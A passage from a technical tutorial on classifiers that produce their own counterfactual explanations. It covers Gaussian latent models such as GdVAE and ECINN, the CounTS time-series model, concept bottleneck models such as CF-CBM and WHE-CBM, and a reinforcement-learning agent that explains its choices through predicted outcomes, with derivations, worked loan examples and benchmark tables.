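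CounterNet is the better fit when keeping changes small matters most, and VCNet when the result has to resemble a real person. VCNet is often more useful for a loan applicant, since a few small changes don't help if nobody with the resulting profile repays. It is also simpler to train, but it depends heavily on the joint training because it has no validity loss.

Many of the failures depend on which losses are used in training. Marszałek and colleagues tested HyConEx on HELOC data with some of its losses removed. With the prediction loss alone, none of the counterfactuals changed the decision. Adding the validity loss raised validity to 1.00, but the counterfactuals were about 15 times as far from the originals as in the full model, and far from any real data. Adding the distance loss but not the plausibility loss made them very close to the originals, but only 39% were in regions as dense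 as the typical training case, compared with 60% for the full model.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Many counterfactuals fail to change the decision | One combined update for conflicting losses, or an autoencoder trained separately from the predictor | Separate the updates, add a validity loss, and check every output with the predictor |
| Validity is unstable during CounterNet's training | Cross-entropy in place of squared error, or an unsuitable learning rate | Return to squared error and tune the learning rate |
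| Counterfactuals are valid but resemble no real case | No plausibility loss | Penalise rare inputs, or use a conditional autoencoder |
| Tiny, meaningless changes flip the decision | The validity loss is updating the predictor | Freeze the predictor in the second update |
| The classifier becomes less accurate | Explanation losses are competing with the prediction loss | Reduce their weights, or keep them away from the classifier |
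| Counterfactuals fail once fixed features are restored | Training ignored the restriction | Restore fixed features before calculating the losses |
| Advice stops working after the model is retrained | Counterfactuals sit too close to the boundary | Train the generator against shifted copies of the predictor |
| People receive long lists of small changes | No loss rewards sparsity | Remove the smallest changes and check the result again |

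## Classifiers whose decision rule yields the counterfactual directly

The bank's linear rule gives a counterfactual in a line of arithmetic, whereas a generator only approximates one. A deep network can use the same arithmetic if it encodes the input as a latent point and classifies that point with a linear rule. The result is a counterfactual point in latent space, which a decoder turns into an altered input.

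### From two Gaussians to a counterfactual

One way to get a linear rule is to model each class in latent space as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with a mean and a covariance. The covariance describes how widely the coordinates spread and how they vary together. Let μ₁ be the mean for approved applicants and μ₀ the mean for refused ones, let both classes share the covariance Σ, and let π₁ and π₀ be the shares of applicants in each class. By Bayes' theorem, the log-odds of approval at a latent point z are

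f(z) = −½(z − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ₁) + ½(z − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ₀) + log(π₁/π₀)

Multiplying out the brackets produces the term zᵀΣ⁻¹z twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. The rest is linear in z:

f(z) = wᵀz + b, where w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) and b = ½μ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₀ − ½μ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₁ + log(π₁/π₀)

If the classes had different covariances, the squared terms would remain and the boundary would usually curve.

Now suppose someone wants a counterfactual with log-odds δ, which corresponds to a probability p through δ = log(p/(1 − p)). Moving a distance κ times w raises f by κwᵀw, so the nearest point with the right log-odds is

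z′ = z + κw, where κ = (δ − f(z)) / wᵀw

This is the same calculation as in the refused loan example, where w was (1, −2), the score was −1 and the target was 0, giving κ = 0.2. Here, z is a latent point instead of an income and a debt.

If the class means are (−1, 0) for refused and (1, 0) for approved, with identity covariance and equal class shares, then w = (2, 0), b = 0 and f(z) is twice the first coordinate. An applicant encoded at (−0.5, 1) has log-odds of approval of −1, or a 27% probability. Raising the log-odds to +1, or a 73% probability, requires κ = (1 − (−1))/4 = 0.5, which moves the applicant to (0.5, 1).

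The second coordinate stays at 1 because it doesn't affect the decision. *Learning Invariances for Interpretability using Supervised VAE* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) ensures that some latent coordinates don't affect the decision by withholding them from the classifier. Changing these coordinates should alter an image's style but not its class.

Requiring too much confidence can make the counterfactual less plausible. A 90% probability requires log-odds of 2.2 and moves the applicant to about (1.1, 1), which is past the average approved applicant in the first coordinate. The formula also gives a point for 99.9%, although hardly any real applicants may be encoded there.

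The formula also requires w to be the same for every input. HyConEx, by Marszałek and colleagues, needs a validity loss because its weights change from input to input.

### The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder

*The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)* (Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues, 2024) builds an image classifier on this calculation. The model has an encoder, a decoder, and a prior encoder, which takes only a class label and outputs the mean and covariance of that class's Gaussian. The classifier applies Bayes' theorem to these Gaussians and has no weights of its own. Each class mean also serves as a prototype, a typical member of the class that the decoder can turn into an image.

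The covariance is diagonal, so the coordinates vary independently within a class. For the two-class counterfactual experiments, Haselhoff and colleagues also make both classes share the same covariance, as the derivation requires.

GdVAE's encoder takes the class as an input, but the class is what the model has to predict. The model therefore starts with the class frequencies as its estimate, draws 20 latent points, classifies them, and uses the average result as its next estimate. It does this three times. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 88.6% when training gave the encoder the true label and 96.0% when training used the same loop. Rebalancing the losses raised it to 99.0%.

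Training minimises the sum of two losses with equal weights:

L₁ = −E[log p(x | y, z)] + KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ p(z | y)) − log p(y)

L₂ = −E[log p(x | y, z)] + KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ p(z)) − E[log p(y | z)]

L₁ and L₂ both start with the reconstruction term of an ordinary variational autoencoder. L₁ also pulls each encoding towards the Gaussian of its own class, and its last term fits the class frequencies. L₂ pulls all encodings towards a single standard Gaussian and penalises wrong classifications. L₁ alone would not be enough, because it does not require an image to be closer to its own class than to the others.

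GdVAE offers two kinds of counterfactual. The local kind takes the shortest path to the requested confidence, while the global kind moves directly toward the prototype of the other class. The global kind shows what the classifier associates with that class in general, but it changes more of the image.

The shortest change depends on how distance is measured. The formula above uses straight-line distance, but Haselhoff and colleagues also use Mahalanobis distance, which makes a step shorter in directions where the data vary more. The direction of the change is then Σw = μ₁ − μ₀, from one class mean to the other. Suppose the means are (−1, −1) and (1, 1) and the variances are 1 and 4. To go from log-odds of −1 to +1, an applicant at (−0.5, 0) moves to about (0.44, 0.24) by straight-line distance and to (0.3, 0.8) by Mahalanobis distance. On face images, the counterfactuals from the two distances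 looked the same.

### Where the calculation stops being exact

The latent step gives exactly the requested log-odds, but the user sees a decoded image, which the classifier must encode again to judge. If the counterfactual at (0.5, 1) decodes to an image that the encoder places at (0.2, 0.9), that image's probability of approval is 60% instead of 73%.

Haselhoff and colleagues add a consistency loss to reduce this error. During training they request random confidences between 5% and 95%, decode the resulting counterfactuals and encode them again. The loss is

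L_con = E[KL(q(z | x′) ‖ q(z′ | x))]

where x′ is the decoded counterfactual and q(z′ | x) is the original encoding shifted by the formula. It is small when the encoder puts the counterfactual back where the formula intended. The loss also changes the encoder that the classifier depends on, so the explanation objective shapes the predictor, which does not happen in CounterNet.

The latent distance is a second approximation, because a short step in latent space can change the image more than a longer step in another direction. Haselhoff and colleagues prove that a straight step is optimal for both of their distances, and they cite earlier work suggesting that Mahalanobis distance in latent space roughly tracks distance between images. This assumes that the encodings follow the class Gaussians. They acknowledge that if the encodings don't, a curved path may give a closer image.

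### What the Gaussian classifier costs in accuracy

Haselhoff and colleagues compared GdVAE with a black-box classifier that has a similar encoder but is free to learn its own features. They also compared it with ProtoVAE, a self-explaining model that classifies by similarity to prototypes but gives no counterfactuals. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and CelebA (celebrity faces, classified here by gender).

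| Classifier | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 99.3% | 69.0% | 96.7% |
| GdVAE | 99.0% | 65.1% | 96.7% |
| ProtoVAE | 99.1% | 76.6% | 96.6% |
| GdVAE with ProtoVAE's data preparation | 98.7% | 76.8% | 96.8% |

The loss in accuracy is negligible on digits and faces and about four percentage points on CIFAR-10, the hardest of the three datasets. Haselhoff and colleagues deliberately used small networks, so the results give little indication of whether the gap would grow or shrink in a large modern classifier. They also placed GdVAE inside StyleGAN, a large pretrained image generator, and produced convincing smiles on 1024 × 1024 pixel faces, but they gave no accuracy figures for that version.

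The prototypes can reveal problems before anyone examines the model's decisions. In a classifier for smiling, the decoded prototypes looked female, which suggested that the model might work less well for men. Its accuracy was 89.9% for men and 91.1% for women, a gap in the expected direction but no larger than the variation between training runs.

### Requested confidence against realism

Haselhoff and colleagues tested their method by requesting counterfactuals at 19 confidence levels, from 5% to 95%, for every test image. They measured the classifier's confidence on each decoded image. The comparison included two post hoc methods: EBPE, which trains a new encoder and decoder for a finished classifier, and C3LT, which trains a network to move points in an existing latent space. A third method took its latent step from ECINN, an earlier method that uses class averages computed after training.

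In the table, "miss" is the root-mean-square difference between requested and actual confidence, in percentage points. The Fréchet Inception Distance measures realism by comparing features of the generated images with those of real ones. The last column is the average squared change per pixel, times 100. Lower is better for all three measures.

| Method | Miss: digits | Miss: smiles | Realism: digits | Realism: smiles | Image change: smiles |
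|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GdVAE, local (Mahalanobis) | 9 | 19 | 90 | 86 | 0.9 |
| GdVAE, global | 7 | 14 | 125 | 129 | 5.8 |
| ECINN's step in GdVAE | 13 | 24 | 87 | 95 | 1.2 |
| EBPE | 7 | 11 | 109 | 192 | 1.5 |
| C3LT | 25 | 20 | 57 | 101 | 4.0 |

On faces, GdVAE's local counterfactuals were the most realistic and changed the image least, but they typically missed the requested confidence by 19 points. The classifier could easily give 56% or 94% to an image that the formula places at exactly 75%. Anyone who reports a confidence with the counterfactual should use the one measured on the decoded image.

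EBPE came closer to the requested confidence on faces, but its images were much less realistic. The comparison is somewhat unfair to EBPE, because every method was trained for only 24 passes through the data, while the original EBPE had 300. With longer training, its realism score improved from 192 to as low as 120. ECINN's step and C3LT both worked inside GdVAE's latent space, so their results measure how well they choose a direction, not how well they would do with their own networks.

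The consistency loss causes part of the trade-off. Without it, GdVAE's counterfactuals for digits still followed the requested confidence fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.9, but most had a confidence close to 0% or 100%. Giving the loss more weight produced more counterfactuals with intermediate confidence but made the images less realistic. Haselhoff and colleagues suggest that this happens because few real images lie near the boundary, such as digits halfway between 0 and 1. A builder who only needs the counterfactual to change the decision can keep the weight low.

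All these tests involved two classes. With more than two, the formula makes the target class rank above the original one, but a third class can rank above both. If the bank also had a "smaller loan" class with its mean at (1, 1), the counterfactual at (0.5, 1) would be nearer to that mean than to the full-approval mean.

### ECINN and exact decoding

An invertible neural network avoids the decoding error because every layer can run backwards. Each latent point corresponds to exactly one input, so no separate decoder is needed. *ECINN* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) adds a counterfactual step to an invertible network already trained to classify images. The network models each class as a Gaussian with identity covariance, so if all classes are equally common, it chooses the class with the nearest mean.

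ECINN encodes the training images once, groups them by predicted class and averages the latent points in each group. Hvilshøj and colleagues expect features unrelated to the class, such as the background, to cancel out in the average. With Δ for the difference between the averages of the target class and the predicted class, and g for the network, the counterfactual is

x′ = g⁻¹(g(x) + αΔ)

This takes one run forwards and one backwards. ECINN produces two counterfactuals for each image. The first uses α₀, the value of α that lands exactly on the boundary, and the second uses α₁ = 0.8 + α₀/2 to get a more convincing example of the target class. In the two-Gaussian example, Δ is (2, 0), so the applicant at (−0.5, 1) has α₀ = 0.25 and α₁ = 0.925. The counterfactuals are (0, 1), with a 50% probability of the target class, and (1.35, 1), with 94%.

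The rule for α₁ is a heuristic and does not guarantee that the counterfactual changes the model's decision. An unusual applicant at (−4, 1) has α₀ = 2 and α₁ = 1.8, so the counterfactual meant to be convincing is (−0.4, 1), which the model still classifies as a refusal. GdVAE's formula avoids this problem because the user chooses the target log-odds directly. ECINN's averages can also differ slightly from the means that the classifier uses, which is why Haselhoff and colleagues call ECINN an approximation of the true decision rule.

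To test whether ECINN leaves irrelevant features unchanged, Hvilshøj and colleagues gave images of digits random new labels and marked each label by the position of a white pixel in the top left corner. The counterfactuals moved the white pixel and kept the digit. On real faces, the counterfactuals for a lipstick classifier changed the whole face in almost the same way as those for a heavy makeup classifier, which means the lipstick classifier had in effect learned to detect makeup.

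Exact inversion guarantees that the network can recover the latent point, but the image may still look wrong. Some faces had small artefacts, and ECINN had trouble opening or closing mouths. Hvilshøj and colleagues attribute these flaws to the small size of their networks, which had about 40 million parameters compared with about 200 million in earlier work on generating images, but they didn't test a larger one.

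The network's accuracy was close to that of Inception-V3, a standard image classifier. Its error rate was higher for smiling (7.4% against 6.6%) and heavy makeup (12.7% against 10.8%), but lower for lipstick (4.9% against 5.7%). Inception-V3 used higher-resolution images, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference.

*On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) later compared ECINN with two search methods, including that of Wachter and colleagues, on a makeup classifier. ECINN changed the decision for 99.3% of faces and the Wachter search for 96.1%. ECINN's images were also more realistic, scoring 98 against 206 on a variant of the Fréchet distance, where lower is better, but the total change to the image was more than four times as large. For pictures, a larger change can be the better explanation, since putting makeup on a face alters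 many pixels and a tiny change may just be an adversarial example. The search methods explained an ordinary network and ECINN explained its own invertible one, so the differences in results could come from the models as well as the methods.

### CounTS and the features that stay fixed

The Gaussian formula moves a point in whatever direction changes the decision, even if that direction partly represents age. *Self-Interpretable Time Series Prediction with Counterfactual Explanations* (Yan and Wang, 2023) introduces CounTS, which is designed to hold such background factors fixed. Its main application is predicting sleep stages from breathing. Older people breathe less regularly and are awake more at night, so a counterfactual for "deep sleep" that doesn't hold age fixed might change a patient's age from 60 to 50.

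CounTS is a variational autoencoder with extra latent variables for background factors, some constant for the whole recording and some that change over time. It uses these variables to make its prediction. To explain the prediction, it follows three steps from the theory of causal inference:

1. Abduction: infer the background factors from the recording and the prediction.
2. Action: replace the recording with an altered one.
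3. Prediction: predict the sleep stage from the altered recording and the original background factors.

CounTS finds the altered recording by gradient search rather than from a formula, and only the restriction on that search is built into the model. Yan and Wang prove that the model can identify the causal effect of changing the recording, but the proof assumes that their causal diagram is correct and that the background factors have already been inferred correctly. The proof does not ensure that a learned factor corresponds to age.

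CounTS was tested on three sleep studies with 5,159 patients in total. Its accuracy ranged from 2.7 percentage points below that of an ordinary model with the same architecture to 1.7 points above it. Its counterfactuals reached the target sleep stage 88.9% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the Wachter search.

In the more important test, Yan and Wang took two consecutive 30-second segments and sought a different sleep stage in the second one only. They divided the change in the second segment by the change in the first, which should have stayed the same. CounTS averaged a ratio of 1.34, better than the Wachter search's 1.16, but it still changed the first segment about three quarters as much as the second. Results were similar on artificial data where only six of twelve inputs affected the label. CounTS again had the best ratio, 1.33, but reached the target less often than the search,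 70% of the time against 78%.

### Diffusion and flow models

Diffusion models can classify images, and they produce sharper ones than most variational autoencoders. *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (2025) describes a model that reconstructs an image under each possible diagnosis and chooses the diagnosis with the smallest reconstruction error. The same model can generate the image under another diagnosis as a counterfactual. In one example, it changed the colour and intensity of a melanoma to turn it into healthy skin. Like GdVAE, it uses one network for the decision and the explanation, but it lacks GdVAE's linear rule for calculating how far to move to reach a chosen confidence. As with VCNet, the classifier still has to check the counterfactual.

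Other recent methods are post hoc because they keep the classifier separate. *LeapFactual* (2025) uses flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into realistic data along a continuous path. *LeapFactual* conditions this path on the label from an existing classifier. *CLEAR* (2026) starts from a partly noised version of the original image and steers it with feedback from a frozen classifier.

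The Gaussian designs are also limited by giving each class a single mean. Some applicants may have been refused for low income and others for high debt, and their average may describe neither group. *DifCluE* (Jain, Sangroya and Vig, 2025) addresses this by clustering the latent space of a diffusion autoencoder to find several directions for each class, which gives several distinct counterfactuals. Haselhoff and colleagues suggest that GdVAE could also use several prototypes per class. But a class made of several Gaussians no longer has linear log-odds against another class, so an approximation or a search would have to replace the one-line formula.

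## Counterfactuals over concepts that people can name

Counterfactuals for loan applicants are easy to read because the inputs, income and debt, already have names. An image classifier's inputs are pixels, and a doctor or patient can learn almost nothing from a list of altered pixels. One remedy is to base the model's output on a short list of named concepts and state the counterfactual in those terms.

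### Why changed pixels explain little

Some pixel changes can alter a classifier's decision without meaning anything to a person. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values. Suppose a linear classifier gives each value a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001. On a scale from 0 to 1, moving every value by 0.01 in the direction that increases the score raises it by 150,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 1.5. That may well change the decision, although nobody could see the difference. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* that such an image often satisfies the usual search for a counterfactual. But it is an adversarial example and doesn't show which features the classifier uses.

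Generative models such as GdVAE and ECINN make visible, realistic changes, but the viewer still has to work out what changed and which changes mattered. For example, ECINN's lipstick counterfactuals altered the whole face. *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* attributes this problem to methods that edit pixels or an entire latent code, because these edits often change several things at once.

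### Deciding from concepts

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. One part, g, turns the input x into a list of concepts c = g(x), and the task predictor f turns those concepts into the output y = f(c). Developers often train both together by minimising

task loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

where each concept loss compares a predicted concept with a label, usually from a human annotator.

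Suppose the bank's model reads a year of bank statements instead of two numbers. A counterfactual over the statements might alter hundreds of transactions by a few pounds each. But if the model first estimates income and debt and then applies the bank's rule, the counterfactual is again a debt of 1.5 instead of 2.

The bottleneck also lets people intervene by overwriting a concept's value to see how the output changes. A loan officer who knows that the debt is really 1.4 can enter that figure, and the score rises from −1 to 4 − 2.8 − 1 = 0.2. But the officer has to know which concept to change. Trying every combination soon becomes impossible as the number of concepts grows, since 118 yes-or-no concepts have more than 10³⁵ combinations.

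### The Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Model

Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a generator that proposes the changes. Their model, CF-CBM, works in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the image x into a Gaussian distribution over latent points z.
2. The concept predictor turns z into concepts c, and the task predictor turns c into a class y.
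3. Another encoder takes z, c, y and the class the user asks about, y′, and outputs a Gaussian over new latent points z′.
4. The same concept predictor turns z′ into counterfactual concepts c′, and the same task predictor classifies c′.

The task predictor takes c′ directly as input, so there is no need to re-encode a decoded image, the step that caused GdVAE's error. The generator can still miss the requested class, but the last step shows when it does.

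The latent points capture dependencies between concepts. If the task is to add two handwritten digits, for example, the first digit can't be both a 3 and a 7. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts, so modelling them directly soon becomes impractical. A continuous latent space can represent the dependencies more efficiently.

During training, the model receives a randomly chosen y′ for each image, as if a user had asked about that class. Training maximises

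λ₁E[log p(c | z)] + log p(y | c) − λ₂KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))
+ λ₃E[log p(y′ | c′)] − λ₄KL(q(z′ | z, c, y, y′) ‖ p(z′ | z, c, y))
− λ₅KL(q(z | x) ‖ q(z′ | z, c, y, y′)) − λ₆KL(p(z) ‖ p(z′ | z, c, y))

The top line rewards predicting the correct concepts and class, and pulls the encodings towards a standard normal distribution, as in any variational autoencoder. No term rewards reconstructing the image, so z only has to hold the information needed to predict the concepts.

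The middle line trains the generator. The λ₃ term is a validity loss, which rewards concepts that the task predictor assigns to y′. The λ₄ term compares the generator's output with a learned prior that does not depend on y′, which limits how far the requested class alone can move the latent point.

The bottom line of the loss keeps the two concept vectors close. The λ₅ term pulls together the two latent distributions for the same image, and the λ₆ term does the same for their priors. If both distributions have a spread of 1 in every direction, the λ₅ divergence is half the squared distance between their centres, so it is 0.5 at a distance of 1 and 2 at a distance of 2. The penalty is based on latent distance rather than the number of concepts changed, so it encourages sparsity but doesn't guarantee it.

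The results depend heavily on these weights. With the standard settings on digit addition, 96.4% of the counterfactuals were valid. When Dominici and colleagues raised the weight of the λ₅ term from 0.55 to 0.70, validity dropped to 74.4%. Doubling the weight of the validity loss instead raised validity to 99.1%, but the counterfactuals changed about three times as many concepts as with the stronger closeness penalty. The λ₆ term made little difference.

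### Predict, intervene, imagine

In an earlier version of the paper, Dominici and colleagues illustrate the model with a knee X-ray. The classes are grade 1 and grade 2 arthritis, and the concepts are "narrow joint space" and "bone spurs".

The model predicts grade 2 after finding bone spurs and a narrow joint space in the image. A doctor intervenes by switching off "bone spurs", and the output stays at grade 2. The doctor then asks the model to imagine grade 1, and it returns a concept vector with bone spurs but no narrow joint space. The doctor learns that the joint space determined the grade, without having to guess which concept to test.

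A simple rule that behaves this way gives 2 points for a narrow joint space and 1 point for bone spurs, and outputs grade 2 if the total is at least 1.5. The X-ray shows both, so it scores 3 points. Removing the bone spurs leaves 2 points, which is still grade 2, while removing the narrow joint space leaves 1 point, which lowers the grade to 1. Removing both would also give grade 1, but it changes more than necessary.

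The task predictor in the paper's experiments is a single linear layer, much like this rule. For a linear rule with two classes and yes-or-no concepts, a developer doesn't need a generator to find the fewest changes that switch the class. They can rank the concepts by how far flipping each one moves the score toward the other class, then flip them in that order until the class changes. A generator is more useful when there are many classes, or when the concepts depend on each other and flipping them one by one could describe an impossible case, such as a digit that is both a 3 and a 7.

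### Validity, sparsity and speed

Dominici and colleagues first tested CF-CBM on three image datasets. In dSprites, the task is to tell whether an image of simple shapes contains a square or a heart, using 7 concepts. In MNIST addition, the model adds two handwritten digits, with 20 concepts and 19 possible sums. CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species, with 118 concepts such as plumage features. They compared CF-CBM with four existing counterfactual methods, which they adapted to work on the concepts of a bottleneck model. BayCon and C-CHVAE search step by step, while VAE-CF and VCNet are generators. The table gives the validity of each method.

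| Method | dSprites | MNIST addition | CUB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayCon | 100.0% | 94.6% | 66.2% | 86.9% |
| C-CHVAE | 98.4% | 94.7% | 78.7% | 90.6% |
| VAE-CF | 100.0% | 82.0% | 95.2% | 92.4% |
| VCNet | 100.0% | 89.9% | 93.1% | 94.3% |
| CF-CBM | 100.0% | 96.4% | 99.0% | 98.5% |

CF-CBM's advantage is largest on tasks with many classes. The published version adds datasets of everyday object photographs and chest X-rays of collapsed lungs. With these included, CF-CBM's average validity is 99.06%, compared with 96.6% for VCNet. The paper's claim of the highest validity on every dataset is slightly too strong, because three other methods reached 100% on the X-rays and CF-CBM reached 99.9%.

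Dominici and colleagues measured sparsity by comparing the number of concepts each counterfactual changed with the fewest changes needed to turn one case in the data into a case of the requested class. CF-CBM was the sparsest method or close to it on every dataset. Its counterfactuals also stayed near concept combinations in the training data, while those from every other method strayed from them on at least one dataset.

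The two search methods took more than a minute on dSprites and up to a few hours on CUB. CF-CBM took less than a second on dSprites and a few seconds on CUB. VAE-CF and VCNet were similarly fast, so the speed comes from using a generator, not from anything specific to CF-CBM.

CF-CBM's extra abilities may make it slightly worse at classification. On CUB, it scored about 91% for telling the species apart, on a scale where guessing scores 50%, compared with 93.0% for a standard bottleneck model and 94.4% for a black box.

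The generator can also work backwards from a corrected decision, which Dominici and colleagues call a task-driven intervention. Suppose the loan officer knows the bank should have approved an applicant but can't tell what the model got wrong. The officer enters "approved", and the model proposes a debt of 1.5 instead of 2, which the officer can check against the statements. To test this, the researchers randomly flipped some of the predicted concepts, gave the generator the true class, and compared its proposals with the true concepts. CF-CBM beat the other methods by up to 78 percentage points. Its proposals are still only suggestions, because the smallest change that produces the right class may not correct the model's actual mistake.

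### How joint training changed the decision rule

In CF-CBM, unlike in CounterNet, the validity and closeness terms also update the parts of the model that make the decision. Dominici and colleagues tested the effect of this by adding a misleading clue to dSprites. The objects were green in 85% of the images with a square or a heart, and red or blue in 85% of the others. Colour therefore predicted the answer fairly well, although the answer did not depend on it.

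They then measured each concept's causal effect, which is how much the prediction changes on average when someone changes that concept. The baseline is a standard bottleneck model, which would get its counterfactuals post hoc.

| Concept | Effect: standard model | Effect: CF-CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Shape 1 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Shape 2 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Shape 3 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Two objects | 0.04 | 0.16 |
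| Colour | 0.17 | 0.02 |

The standard model relied on colour about as much as on shape, while CF-CBM almost ignored colour. Dominici and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that counterfactuals be small. If a model relies on both shape and colour, a counterfactual may have to change both to change the class, but if the model relies on shape alone, changing the shape is enough. The training terms therefore favour a rule that depends on few concepts.

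The model probably kept shape and dropped colour because of the prediction loss, since shape predicts the label every time and colour only 85% of the time. The pressure towards sparsity does not explain the choice, because a rule based only on colour would be just as sparse. If the prediction loss is the reason, joint training would not help with a misleading clue that matched the labels perfectly. The experiment did not include such a clue.

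The drop for colour is far larger than the variation between the five runs, but the gains for the shapes are uncertain, with a standard error of 0.15 on the 0.30 for shape 1. The effect of having two objects became four times as large, even though the number of objects is irrelevant once the shapes are known. The standard model also used different loss weights, which may account for some of the difference. A simpler decision rule is useful even if it doesn't make the explanations more faithful.

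The effects on the other two datasets were in the same direction but much smaller. Dominici and colleagues compared the average effects of the most influential tenth of the concepts and the least influential half.

| Dataset | Concepts | Standard model | CF-CBM | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST addition | Top 10% | 0.1589 | 0.1827 | 0.0001 |
| MNIST addition | Bottom 50% | 0.0308 | 0.0257 | 0.2437 |
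| CUB | Top 10% | 0.0093 | 0.0131 | below 0.0001 |
| CUB | Bottom 50% | 0.0016 | 0.0013 | below 0.0001 |

The decrease for the weaker digit concepts was not statistically significant. On CUB, the relative change for the top concepts is about 40%, but changing one of them still moves the prediction by only about one percentage point.

### What the concepts can hide

A concept bottleneck needs a source of concepts. Human annotators chose the 118 features in CUB. For the everyday objects and the chest X-rays, Dominici and colleagues extracted the concepts automatically, using models that connect images with text. In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) review more than 100 papers on concept bottlenecks and find that automatic extraction is increasingly common. They warn that it may only replace the need for labels with the need for a suitable pretrained model.

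If the list leaves out information the task requires, the model becomes less accurate or passes that information on in another way. Such omissions are one cause of concept leakage, in which a predicted concept carries information that its name does not cover. Suppose the bank statements reveal the applicant's postcode, and people in one area default more often. A model trained to predict repayment can improve its predictions by raising its debt estimates for that area. An applicant there with income 4 and a true debt of 1.5 should narrowly qualify for the loan. The model estimates the debt at 1.7, so the score is −0.4 and it refuses the loan. According to the counterfactual, a debt of 1.5 would have been enough for approval, but the applicant's debt is already 1.5.

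According to Knab and colleagues, training both parts of a bottleneck together can cause leakage, and continuous concept values are more prone to it than yes-or-no values. CF-CBM trains all its parts together, and during training it uses probabilities instead of yes-or-no samples because sampling disrupts the gradients. The colour experiment could not detect any colour information that leaked through the shape concepts, because it measured the effect of changing the colour concept, not the colours in the image.

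Training the two parts independently usually reduces leakage, but it can require concept labels for both. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the usual design, in which each concept has its own latent representation. Training that representation to predict its concept does not stop it from holding other information. Researchers can now measure leakage in several ways, including tests based on information theory and on interventions, but Knab and colleagues find no standard procedure.

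Even without leakage, a counterfactual over concepts doesn't explain how the model inferred those concepts from the image. "Without a narrow joint space, the grade would have been 1" may be true of the task predictor even if the model misclassified a shadow as a narrow joint space. Similarly, a detector for a bird's throat colour can learn to rely on the wing in photographs if the wing predicts throat colour well enough. In *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) criticise existing models in general for making it hard to verify whether a concept comes from the right part of the image, and propose tying each concept to a specific region.

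The survey describes two more problems for counterfactuals. First, a concept value of zero can mean that the concept is absent, that the evidence for it is weak, or that its presence is unknown, so an explanation that sets "bone spurs" to zero is ambiguous. Second, most bottleneck models learn correlations without representing how one concept causes another. A counterfactual may therefore remove the narrow joint space but keep the bone spurs, without any evidence that a knee could change that way.

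### Showing where a concept changes

*Spatial Compositional Counterfactuals in Concept Bottleneck Models* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) supplies part of the missing link between concepts and the image. Its model, WHE-CBM (short for "Would-Have-Expected"), keeps a map for each concept instead of a single value, so the value for "bone spurs" can be high at one edge of the joint and low elsewhere. An earlier method, *Show and Tell*, built such maps without human labels.

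WHE-CBM adds a learned editor for counterfactuals. A user selects an object in the image and a desired class, and the editor outputs a sparse set of changes to the concept maps. Each change has a location, a direction and a size in log-odds. For example, lowering "bone spurs" by 3 at one spot could take its log-odds from 1.5 to −1.5, which reduces its probability from 82% to 18%. CF-CBM would only indicate that the concept should be absent.

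The paper reports better validity and sparsity than CF-CBM on several kinds of benchmark. The edits mostly changed the selected object and left other objects in the scene alone. The maps make it easier to notice when, for example, a throat detector responds to the wing. But the network produces the maps itself, so a high value at one spot does not prove that the evidence came from there.

Oueslati and colleagues also turn the changed concept into an altered picture. They place a concept bottleneck inside a diffusion model's network. To make a face smile, their method adds some noise to the photograph, switches on "smiling" in the bottleneck and removes the noise in steps. At each step, a mask limits the changes to the regions that most affect the concept.

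On photographs of celebrities, Oueslati and colleagues' method produced a smile in 97.9% of edits, as judged by a separate classifier, compared with 99.8% for an earlier method that steers diffusion with an external classifier. Its average pixel change was 31% smaller. When the researchers tried to add beards to women, a rare combination in the training data, their method succeeded 1.3% of the time and the earlier one 74.8%. They regard this as respect for the natural data, since the earlier method pasted on unconvincing beards. But their method therefore can't show how a classifier would treat an unusual person. And because a separate classifier judged the edits, the pictures are better evidence of what a concept looks like than of why a particular model made its decision.

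### Agents that decide from predicted outcomes

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. People often want to know why it chose one action over another, so the contrast is between two actions in the same situation rather than two inputs. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, build the explanation into the way the agent chooses its actions.

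An ordinary agent estimates a single value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, which is the total reward it expects afterwards. Lin and colleagues' agent first predicts a list of outcomes that people can name, such as fuel use or a safe landing, and then computes the value from the list:

Q(s, a) = C(Q_F(s, a))

Here Q_F is the list of predicted outcomes, and C is a learned function that combines them. This is a concept bottleneck whose concepts describe future outcomes.

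Suppose a lending agent compares a full loan with a smaller one. It predicts interest of 3 and losses of 4 for the full loan, and interest of 2 and losses of 1 for the smaller one. If C is interest minus losses, the values are −1 and 1, so the agent prefers the smaller loan by 2. The lower interest contributes −1 to that preference and the lower losses contribute 3, for a total of 2. Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound if its contributions add up to the preference.

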